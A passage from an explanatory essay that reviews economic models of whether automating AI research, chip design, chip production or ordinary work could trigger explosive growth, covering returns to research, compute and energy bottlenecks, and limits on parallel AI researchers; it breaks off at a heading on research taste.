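The result is sensitive to c. If the brain does ten times as much computing as Erdil and Besiroglu assume, which is within the range of estimates they cite, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6 per cent. They reply that hardware prices halve roughly every two and a half years, so a tenfold difference would disappear in a little over eight years.

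Their estimate also leaves out robots, which matters more for ordinary work than for software research. They put the cost of an industrial robot for jobs such as spot welding at around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, the same formula would give growth of about 7 per cent.

The formula also assumes that AI workers can work with very little equipment. Its best mix of spending gives each of them about $6,400 of other capital, while American workers had about $390,000 each in 2019, including buildings. That might be enough for an AI bookkeeper, but an AI that assembles gearboxes would need much more. So 30 per cent looks too high for an economy that still makes physical things.

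Chips wear out and factories take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI workers and other capital lost 30 per cent of their value each year, the economy would need to save 40 per cent of its output instead of 20. Some East Asian countries have saved that much. They also conclude that it makes little difference if investment lags savings by a few years. But their equations suggest that an average delay of just over three years would reduce growth from 30 per cent a year to about 19 per cent. That is nearly double the 10 per cent or so that China sustained while catching up with richer countries, but well below Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth.

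A further objection, which Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept, is that adding workers doesn't by itself make products better. Doubling the human population might double output and leave everyone as rich as before. AI workers don't eat the extra food or live in the extra houses, so each person would have to consume much more. Erdil and Besiroglu reply, as Davidson does, that everyone could live as the rich already do. Even so, they expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI can't speed up research. This is a real concession to the claim that research matters more, since their main argument is about replacing labour in general.

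### Combining the two loops

Erdil and Besiroglu also have a version in which AI does research as well as production. Suppose output doubles and the economy spends twice as much on both research and machines. At the usual estimate for the American economy, where λ/β is 0.32, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 25 per cent. Let d be the elasticity of output with respect to machines, so that doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^d. Growth accelerates if the two effects together more than double output again, which requires:

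λ/β + d > 1

When λ/β is 0.32, d must exceed 0.68 for the condition to hold. If output is fully proportional to capital, d is 1, and the condition holds however hard ideas are to find, as long as research still produces something. Automated production therefore makes the size of β much less important.

Automated research doesn't do the same for production. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI does all the research but people are still essential to making goods. With λ/β at one-third, the long-run growth rate of productivity rises from a third of the population growth rate to a half. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, that is a rise from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year, once the temporary burst of faster growth has faded.

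Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research alone is more likely than automating production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth. They think it is also more likely to have a more explosive effect. The outcome depends on whether λ/β is above 1 for automated researchers, as it may be in some fields, such as chips.

### A condition with four sectors

In their 2026 paper, Davidson and colleagues combine these loops in one model and allow AI to do only some of the work. The model economy has four sectors: production of goods and services, research on AI software, research on chips, and all other research. The amount of AI work depends on how many chips the economy has, how powerful they are, and how efficiently the software uses them.

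Growth explodes if an increase in AI work leads to a further increase that is larger than the first. To see when this happens, suppose that AI does half the tasks in one of these sectors, and that the amount of AI work rises by 1 per cent:

- **Software research.** Research effort rises by half a per cent. The returns to research effort, λ/β, are about 1 for software, so efficiency eventually rises by half a per cent too. The weight of software research is 1.
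- **Chip research.** Effort again rises by half a per cent, but λ/β is about 5, because β is only 0.2. Chips eventually become 2.5 per cent more powerful, which gives a weight of 5.
- **Production.** Labour accounts for about two-thirds of output, so output rises by a third of a per cent. Some of that buys machines, which raise output again, until the total increase is half a per cent. The economy can then own half a per cent more chips, so the weight is 1.
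- **General research.** Here λ/β is about one-third, so productivity rises by a sixth of a per cent. Extra machines bring the increase in output to a quarter of a per cent, and the weight is 0.5.

Adding up the four effects gives the condition for explosive growth, in which each name stands for the share of that sector's tasks that AI does:

production + software research + 5 × chip research + 0.5 × general research > 1

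The first four cases below come from the paper, and the last two follow from the same weights:

| Tasks that AI does | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| 13% in every sector | 0.13 × 7.5 = about 1 |
| 17% of software and chip research | 0.17 × 6 = about 1 |
| 20% of chip research | 0.2 × 5 = 1 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1 + 0.05 × 6.5 = about 1.33 |
| All production | 1 |
| All general research | 0.5 |

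A sum of exactly 1 produces exponential growth, as in the simple model where machines do all production. Growth speeds up well before that point. In a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, say that automating 8 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough to double the long-run growth rate. (The column also gives chip research about ten times the effect of production, but its threshold of 13 per cent fits a weight of 5. With a weight of 10, the threshold would be 8 per cent. Ten is the ratio of chip research to *general* research.)

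If the sum is just above 1, output might still take many decades to explode. The fourth case is further above this threshold. In the paper's simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite. Automating 5 per cent of ordinary work adds only 0.05 to the sum, while automating 5 per cent of chip research adds 0.25.

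Anthropic reports that AI completes 26 per cent of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision, which gives a rough idea of how far away the threshold is. If that figure held for all software research, and if supervised work counted as automated, software research would contribute 0.26 towards the threshold of 1. Automating 15 per cent of chip research as well would then be enough to reach it.

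### What the weights imply for the claim

In this model, automating a given share of chip research does five times as much for growth as automating the same share of ordinary work. Software research counts the same as ordinary work, and general research, which covers most of science and engineering, counts for half as much. Automating research therefore matters more than automating ordinary work only for chips. Even an AI that did all the research outside computing, including medicine, materials and energy, would leave the sum at 0.5.

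This is awkward for Karnofsky's original claim, which was about automating all of science and technology. Automating all research would bring the sum to 6.5, far above the threshold, but chips would account for 5 of that. A cure for cancer would be very valuable, but wouldn't make it much easier to run more AI researchers.

The case for research is stronger when the comparison is made per job, because the weights apply to equal shares of each sector's tasks and the sectors differ enormously in size. An AI that took over a fifth of chip researchers' work would put very few people out of a job, but in this model it would be enough to reach the threshold. Automating ordinary work would reach the threshold on its own only if all of that work were automated. A forecaster who watched only the labour market could therefore miss the change. But an AI that could do a fifth of chip research could probably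 also do a good deal of other office work, so automation would be unlikely to increase in one sector alone.

The condition also doesn't account for how quickly each loop runs. A company can start using a more efficient algorithm almost at once, while the loop through production requires sales, investment and construction, which take time. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect the larger economic loops to be slower, and leave them out of their main calculation. They add that a small version of these loops already operates inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Revenue at these companies has been growing about threefold a year, although investors still fund most of their spending.

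### How much depends on the estimates

Davidson and colleagues get a threshold as low as 13 per cent partly because their main model has no bottlenecks. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, so enough AI work on some tasks can always make up for a shortage of people on others. They accept that real economies have bottlenecks but argue that explosive growth can still happen if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

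The calibration also assumes that researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1). The value of λ affects the speed of the explosion more than the threshold, because the threshold depends only on λ/β, which barely changes with λ. If research effort suddenly rose a hundredfold, progress would be 100 times faster with a λ of 1 but only ten times faster with a λ of 0.5. The six-year figure is therefore much less secure than the condition for an explosion.

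The research weights depend on estimates of β, while ordinary work's weight of 1 does not. Doubling a sector's β halves its weight. For chips, the alternative β of 0.3 lowers the weight from 5 to 3.3. AI would then have to do 30 per cent of chip research, or 17 per cent of the tasks in every sector, to reach the threshold. Trammell and Korinek add that the figure of 5 assumes chip research gained nothing from discoveries in other industries. Chipmakers have relied on advances in optics, chemistry and software, so the true weight is probably lower. It would have to fall by four-fifths, from 5 to 1, to equal the weight of ordinary work.

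The estimate for software has less room for error. Cunningham and colleagues also get returns of about 1, by dividing growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research effort, both of which roughly tripled each year. Both groups rely on the same estimate of algorithmic progress, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same growth in effort, these would put the weight between about 0.4 and 2.1. At 0.4, full software automation with 5 per cent elsewhere gives a sum of only about 0.7, and the six-year singularity no longer occurs.

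General research ranks below ordinary work only because the economy-wide β is estimated at about 3, a figure that critics of the productivity data dispute. If β were 1, as patent counts might suggest, general research would have a weight of 1.5 and outrank ordinary work.

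## Whether the loop can run without automated chip and energy production

The case for watching the automation of research is simplest if automated researchers can speed up AI progress using only existing chips. They could then make an enormous difference before robots do any construction work. But if progress soon requires more chip factories and power stations, the loop can't go much faster than builders, miners and electricians, or the machines that replace them, can work.

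### Three loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three ways for AI to improve AI. It could write better software for existing chips, design better chips that existing factories can make, or build more chip factories and the power supply for their chips. They measure progress in all three as *effective compute*, which is computing power adjusted for better software. An algorithm that does the same job with half the computing power doubles the effective compute of every chip.

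| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Length of one cycle | Room for growth | Chance of accelerating by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model, less for later adjustments | A trillionfold | 50% |
| Chip design | All the thinking in chip research, at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print the chips | A millionfold | 65% |
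| Chip production | All the work of building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 100,000-fold with energy collected on Earth | 80% |

The percentages rise to 75 per cent for the software and chip-design loops together and 90 per cent for all three loops. They are very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The paper estimates that software could become about a trillion times more efficient before reaching its ceiling. Part of this estimate comes from a comparison with the brain. Training the first human-level AI might take 10^29 calculations, whereas a person's brain performs about 10^24 by the age of 30, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. The remaining factor of ten million is a guess at how far software could surpass the brain, which the paper treats as very uncertain. In recent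 years, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought a jump about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, so a trillionfold increase would bring four such jumps.

AI will probably take over software research first, because that work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip researchers learn much of their skill through apprenticeship, and they have to test their ideas on physical equipment. Automating chip production requires capable robots, and robotics has improved more slowly than other areas of AI.

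### The software loop step by step

Suppose that an AI company's systems can do all of its research, and that the company gets no more chips. The loop then works like this:

1. The company divides its chips between running AI researchers, testing their ideas and training new models.
2. The researchers find software that does the same work with half the computing.
3. The company uses the gain to run twice as many researchers, or to train a more capable model.
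4. This larger or cleverer workforce looks for the next doubling, which is harder to find.

In the simplest model, progress accelerates when the returns to research effort, λ/β, are above 1. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which the first doubling takes a month. If the returns are 3, the next four doublings take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If the returns are 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last.

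Even the version of the loop that fades would improve AI software about 30-fold in its first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that software and hardware together have recently been improving AI 64-fold a year, so a fading loop could still feel nearly as fast as today's progress. The systems it improved would also already be able to do all of an AI company's research.

### Estimates of the returns

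The returns to research can be estimated before AI does all of it, by comparing how fast the number of researchers and software efficiency grow. If the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and software efficiency doubles every nine, each doubling of researchers yields roughly 1.3 doublings of efficiency.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho did a more careful statistical version of this for five kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). For computer vision, they measured efficiency by the computing needed to train a program to a given standard of image recognition, and research effort by the number of people who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning. Ho and Whitfill (2025) also used author counts for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

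Eth and Davidson also give a cruder estimate of returns for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 4.

| Software | Source | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
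| Reinforcement learning | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.6 | – |
| Computer chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.8 | – |
| Solvers for logic problems | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 3.5 | – |
| Linear programming | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 1.1 | – |
| Three subfields of AI | Ho and Whitfill | 1.2–1.9 | 0.4–3.2 across the three |
| Algorithms in general | Eth and Davidson | 4 | – |

Nearly all the central estimates are above 1, but the two highest come from software that mostly has little in common with modern AI. Only one of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is 1.07.

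The computer vision estimate is for the efficiency of *training* a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can employ depends on the efficiency of *running* one. The difference may not matter much, because OpenAI found that in image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15.

Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast the loop would run. If efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, progress would be ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

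A λ of 1.4 is suspiciously high, however. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though some of the extra researchers would be expected to duplicate each other's work. A likely explanation is that the estimate includes the effects of computing power, which was growing at the same time. If λ is 1 and the ratio λ/β stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. If the ratio is also too high, which Chan and colleagues accept is possible for the same reason, there may be no acceleration at all.

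Eth and Davidson adjust the estimates in both directions. The efficiency figures leave out improvements that developers make after training, such as fine-tuning or better tools, and don't fully count new abilities. Either omission could mean the true returns are up to twice as high, so Eth and Davidson's best guess is between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because software improved while researchers were getting more chips every year. These adjustments rest on judgement and are as large as most of the differences between the measured estimates. Eth and Davidson put the chance of a software-only explosion on fixed hardware at 30 to 60 per cent.

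### The compute objection

A million AI researchers could have many ideas, but the company running them would still need chips to find out which ones work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its R&D computing in 2024 for final training runs, and the other 90 per cent for experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

Suppose that 1 per cent more thinking raises research effort by a third of a per cent, and 1 per cent more computing for experiments raises it by two-thirds of a per cent. Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips then raises research effort by only 26 per cent. According to an automated summary posted under Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, this assumption divides the returns by about three, to below 1. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between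 0.4 and 0.6.

That calculation sets the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments at 1. The objection is stronger if the two are poor substitutes. Erdil and Barnett use 0.7, an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing. If thinking and experiments start with equal weight, an elasticity of 0.7 means that 100 times as much thinking makes research 3.7 times as fast. Even unlimited thinking makes it only five times as fast, and the rising difficulty of research then slows it down. Factories are a poor guide to software research, but any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on research speed if the amount of experimentation is fixed.

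A fixed number of chips may still be able to run a growing number of experiments, though. If better software halves the computing needed for an experiment of a given size, the same chips can run twice as many. If the number of experiments grows as fast as the number of researchers, the fixed supply of chips doesn't weaken the loop.

This reply fails if useful experiments have to get larger as the models do, since an idea that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one. A company might use its efficiency gains to train models that would once have taken twice the computing power. If it then has to test ideas on correspondingly larger models, it can run no more experiments than before.

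Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried both assumptions in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing has become cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and how far companies shifted their spending in response suggests how well one can replace the other. When Whitfill and Wu measured total computing power, they estimated an elasticity well above 1, which would let extra researchers make up for a shortage of chips. When they measured computing power relative to the size of the leading models, the estimate was close to zero, which would rule out a software-only explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

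So a lot depends on how much a company can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Eth and Davidson add that automated researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and focus on methods such as prompting that need little computing power. But predicting how a known method will perform at a larger scale is easier than discovering which new method will work best at that scale.

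Past software improvements have also depended on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power and fairly small gains otherwise. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that training became about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times as efficient for small ones.

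In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which capabilities equal T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times as capable, but raising A from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, that developers may have looked for algorithms that suit enormous training runs because they expected to have more chips every year, and would look for other kinds of algorithms if they stopped getting more chips.

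A fixed supply of chips would probably weaken the software loop considerably, but the historical data can't show whether it would push the loop below the threshold, because the numbers of chips and researchers grew together. Experiments inside the companies could provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier method, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

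OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company considers AI labour worth chips it could have used for experiments. But the share may have started very low, so its growth is weak evidence of how much a million AI researchers would add.

### What the models of 2026 add

In the simplest equations, every improvement feeds back into research at once. In practice, training a better model can take three months or more. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90 per cent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months, or into eight months if each took 75 per cent as long. A company would have to use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs, which leaves less for improving the models.

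Ord doubts that the cycle can keep getting shorter. An AI system can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but if the model itself stays the same, the gains probably run out quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades.

Ord thinks the growth rate could plausibly rise while AI takes over the research, level off once the cycle can't get any shorter, and fall as the technology approaches some ceiling. Growth in the middle period would be ordinary exponential growth, though possibly very fast. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, developers would still make a decade of progress every year.

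Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one used for infectious diseases. Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 30 per cent more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model. If the same improvement makes further progress 10 per cent harder, the reproduction number is 15/10, or 1.5. Gains grow from one cycle to the next when the number is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

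In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing the loop's reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore isn't evidence that the loop can sustain itself, and the loop could pass the threshold before anybody noticed an acceleration. The length of the cycle also limits how fast the effect of an improvement can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much the company spends.

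A group of companies can also pass the threshold when none of them would alone. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each gains another 0.3 from the other's discoveries, the number for the pair is 1.1. Estimates for a single company could therefore fall below the threshold even when the industry as a whole is above it.

Burtsev's example scenarios show how much feedback can matter on either side of the threshold:

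| Feedback | Years until human-level AI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| Always below the threshold | 21 | 53 |
| Slightly above it for a time | 13 | 12 |
| Far above it for a time | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The 24 years roughly match recent expert surveys, but Burtsev chose the other values to produce contrasting cases, so the table isn't a forecast. In every case that passes the threshold, the reproduction number later drops below 1 again, because the model assumes that research gets ever harder as it nears a fixed frontier. A new kind of AI could move that frontier and start the loop again.

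Cunningham and colleagues come closest to measuring the loop. They estimate that making software 1 per cent more efficient adds about 0.065 points to a capabilities index. With returns to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by at least 1 per cent, so the threshold is a rise in research productivity of about 15 per cent per point. Their figure for recent progress is 9 per cent per point, based on a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points, but they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

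They also expect growth to come in spurts. Suppose that running a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed no computing, the total would only halve. Some software is also already near its limit. A program that runs at half a chip's theoretical maximum speed can only get twice as fast. So even if the reproduction number is above 1 this year, it may not be next year.

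### Better chips from existing factories

If the software loop falls short, better chips could make up the difference. Much of the work of improving chips is also research, so the claim that automated research matters most doesn't depend on software alone. AI could do the thinking at Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the lithography machines, while people kept running the factories.

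In 1985, Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the faster researchers would need one year for the second and six months for the third, and speed would become infinite after four years. Ord points out that this scenario leaves out the fact that each generation of chips has required more labour and capital than the last. It also leaves out the time it takes to make a chip.

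The returns to chip research look high. According to Eth and Davidson, each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, or five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. But much of that money paid for equipment and experiments, which extra thinking doesn't supply. The figures also include savings that came from larger factories and more experienced workers rather than from research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill still expect a doubling of thinking alone to more than double chip performance.

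Factories can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips add little to the world's computing power. The same paper estimates that making as many new chips as there are existing AI chips would take about a year, because Nvidia's AI chip sales had been doubling annually. The pace has since picked up. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, or doubles every seven months.

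Present technology also allows only about a hundredfold improvement in chip design, far below the millionfold ceiling. The rest would require chips that approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computing can use for each step. Making those chips would almost certainly take new manufacturing machines, which somebody would have to build and install. The chip-design loop could therefore run for some time without automated construction, but it probably couldn't reach its ceiling.

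### Factories, electricity and robots

TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. If every new chip factory takes more than three years, automated researchers developed tomorrow would have to rely until about 2030 on factories that are already built or under construction.

Electricity may run short sooner. A one-gigawatt data centre uses nearly 9 terawatt-hours a year, and the world generates roughly 31,000. Suppose AI starts with ten such data centres and its computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year. With no improvement in energy efficiency, it would need all the world's electricity in about five years. If chips did 40 per cent more computing per unit of electricity each year, it would take about seven. Computing capacity therefore can't keep growing at its present rate for another decade without an extraordinary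 expansion of the power supply.

Local opposition is already slowing data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite reporting by *The Economist* that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled in three years. Automated research would do little to persuade planning committees to approve such projects.

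How much a shortage matters depends on how many chips are available when human-level AI becomes possible. Burtsev assumes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as human-level AI, and that capacity grows by about 28 per cent a year. In the scenario slightly above the threshold, software improvements alone would take about 12 years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. If there is initially eight times as much computing as human-level AI needs, chip supply causes no delay. With only twice as much, superintelligence arrives about four years later. With three-quarters as much, human-level AI itself arrives about a year late.

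At today's growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, a hundredfold increase would take less than four years, so these delays depend heavily on how long the boom lasts. Burtsev also treats the shortage only as a limit on which systems a company can run. If it also left fewer chips for experiments, it would weaken the loop itself.

Automated factories and robots would ease the limit on construction more than the limit on materials. If robots can do all the mining, transport, building and operating, then machines are making machines, and any improvement in their design takes this loop above the threshold unless raw materials become much harder to extract. In the past, innovation has more than made up for scarcer materials. This is why Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give chip production the best odds of accelerating by itself, although it would be the last loop to start.

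The production loop would also start slowly. If a complete set of robots, mines, factories and power stations takes three years to build a copy of itself, the total stock grows by about 26 per cent a year. AI computing grows much faster than that today, probably because AI companies are buying a rising share of what existing factories and power stations can supply, and that share can't rise indefinitely. Robots would need to shorten the building time substantially before the loop grew faster than AI computing does now.

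There is no obvious physical reason why chip and energy production couldn't expand faster than it does today. Under ideal conditions, a population of fruit flies can double in about a day, which also doubles the number of fly brains. Those brains can't run arbitrary programs, and making a general-purpose chip may take much longer. Still, the example suggests that the three-year figure reflects present-day construction rather than a physical limit.

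The production loop complicates the claim that research matters more. An AI that can run it has to dig, drive, weld and wire, so it would be well on the way to matching humans at work in general, both physical and office. If the software and chip-design loops fade, automated research brings a burst of progress, and how far AI advances after that depends on automating ordinary jobs.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill consider three scenarios fairly plausible. In the first, neither software nor chip design is enough to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its 2020–2024 pace until automated industry gradually speeds it up. In the second, software quickly improves about a thousandfold, then progress stalls until more factories are built. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to build factories so much faster that there is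 no noticeable pause. Automated research would be an excellent milestone for forecasters in the third scenario, but in the first they would learn more from tracking progress in robotics.

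## Number, speed and quality of automated researchers

The simplest equations for these loops count researchers and treat them all as equally good, so better software only increases their number. But a company could also use better software to run the same number of researchers faster, or to train more capable ones. Chan and colleagues expect each generation of AI to give companies a "larger, smarter, and faster" research workforce, but these three changes don't have the same effect on progress.

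### Number against speed

Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for Epoch AI, that doubling the inputs to research may not double its useful output. A gearbox company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can make twice as many of the same gearboxes, but making the same discovery twice adds almost nothing. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Some steps also have to be done in order, because researchers can't plan the next experiment properly until they see the result of the last one.

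The parallelisation exponent, λ, accounts for both problems. If λ is 0.5, a company with 100 times as many researchers makes progress only ten times as fast. If its existing researchers instead think 100 times as fast, they duplicate no more work than before and reach each step sooner, so progress could be up to 100 times as fast.

Waiting for experiments eats into that advantage quickly, because faster thinking doesn't make an experiment finish any sooner:

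| Share of a project spent waiting for experiments | Speed-up if thinking is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 2 |

If researchers spend a tenth of their time waiting, a hundredfold gain in speed is worth slightly less than the tenfold gain from having more researchers. They could work on other projects while they wait, but that would bring back some of the losses from parallel work.

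With a fixed supply of chips, a company has to choose between more AI researchers and faster ones. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine chips that could run either ten million AI researchers at human speed or 200,000 at 50 times human speed. With a λ of 0.5 and no waiting, the smaller, faster group would do about seven times as much research.

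### A ceiling on parallel work

In the standard equation, a λ below 1 makes extra researchers less useful, but enough of them can still make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, installing and testing improvements. An AI company couldn't skip these rounds by testing every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion versions to test.

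Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning anything that lets researchers divide their work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include software that coordinates teams of AI agents and an accurate simulator of a production line, on which engineers could test many changes at once. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing.

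What follows automation then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the number of researchers, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

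Past growth rates can't show which of these will happen. Trammell thinks parallelisation technology has generally improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers has limited progress more, so the historical data are little help in locating the ceiling. The research effort behind Moore's law grew 18-fold in 43 years, which left plenty of time to develop better tools and ways of organising laboratories. But *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

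The historical estimates can still help rule out an explosion. If AI software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown (returns below 1), the software loop won't explode on fixed chips in Trammell's model either. But returns above 1 are no longer enough to conclude that it will.

Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling greatly, perhaps all at once, and still thinks automating R&D will probably produce a technological explosion. The argument weakens the case for any particular date more than it weakens the case for a large acceleration.

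### The evidence on λ

Nobody has a good measurement of λ on its own, because the losses from parallel work are hard to separate from the rising difficulty of research. The estimate of 1.4 from counts of AI authors probably reflects growth in computing power. Fort and colleagues' patent records are more direct evidence and suggest a λ of about a quarter in the late 1970s and about a half by the 2010s. But these figures describe ordinary differences in budgets, not a sudden hundredfold rise in the number of researchers.

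The uncertainty matters far more for a surge in research than for ordinary growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a decade in which research effort grows fivefold every year. With no losses from parallel work, productivity rises about 50-fold, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. Repeating the calculation with a lower λ, and lowering β in proportion so that the model fits past growth equally well, gives much smaller gains:

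| λ | Rise in productivity over the decade | Equivalent years at the usual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 50-fold | over 300 |
| 0.5 | about 16-fold | about 220 |
| 0.3 | about 4.5-fold | about 120 |

Even the lowest figure would be extraordinary, but it is less than a tenth of the highest, and historical growth rates can't be used to tell which is right. λ may also fall as the workforce expands. The same paper suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers could take on the most easily divided work first, leaving later arrivals with work that is harder to divide.

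Trammell proposes measuring the losses from crowding directly. Experimenters could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. Keeping the time short would help separate these losses from the effect of the problem getting harder.

### Slower and faster companies

Without such experiments, Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by asking how much progress would suffer if researchers were slower, fewer and less talented. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip:

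| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as at a leading AI company | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| Total computing (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of AI researchers working at 50 times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. They argue that if losing speed, staff and talent slows progress that much, gaining them should speed it up by a similar amount. They expect AutomatedCorp to improve algorithms at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

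They allow for crowding by making the increase in staff much larger than the cut. In effect, they assume a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000, so the extra staff contribute about a threefold gain in each range. Multiplying this by the 50-fold gain in speed gives about 150 times as much effective labour, before any improvement in quality. A guess of 20 therefore includes a large discount for limited computing power.

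The comparison is not fully symmetrical. People lose time getting started and switching between tasks, so they may get much less done in a week than a fiftieth of what they do in a year. A company also chooses its staff to suit its chips, so a large cut in staff could slow it more than a large increase would speed it up. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water would lose most of its wheat, but one with 100 times as much water would hardly grow any more.

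Greenblatt and Lifland reply that computing power for AI research has grown more than ten-millionfold since 2012, so today's balance of chips and people can't be special. Their reply isn't entirely convincing, because the computing power needed for useful experiments may have grown just as much. The thought experiment is a good challenge to anyone who expects almost no acceleration, but it isn't much evidence for an acceleration factor of 20 rather than 5.

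### Research taste

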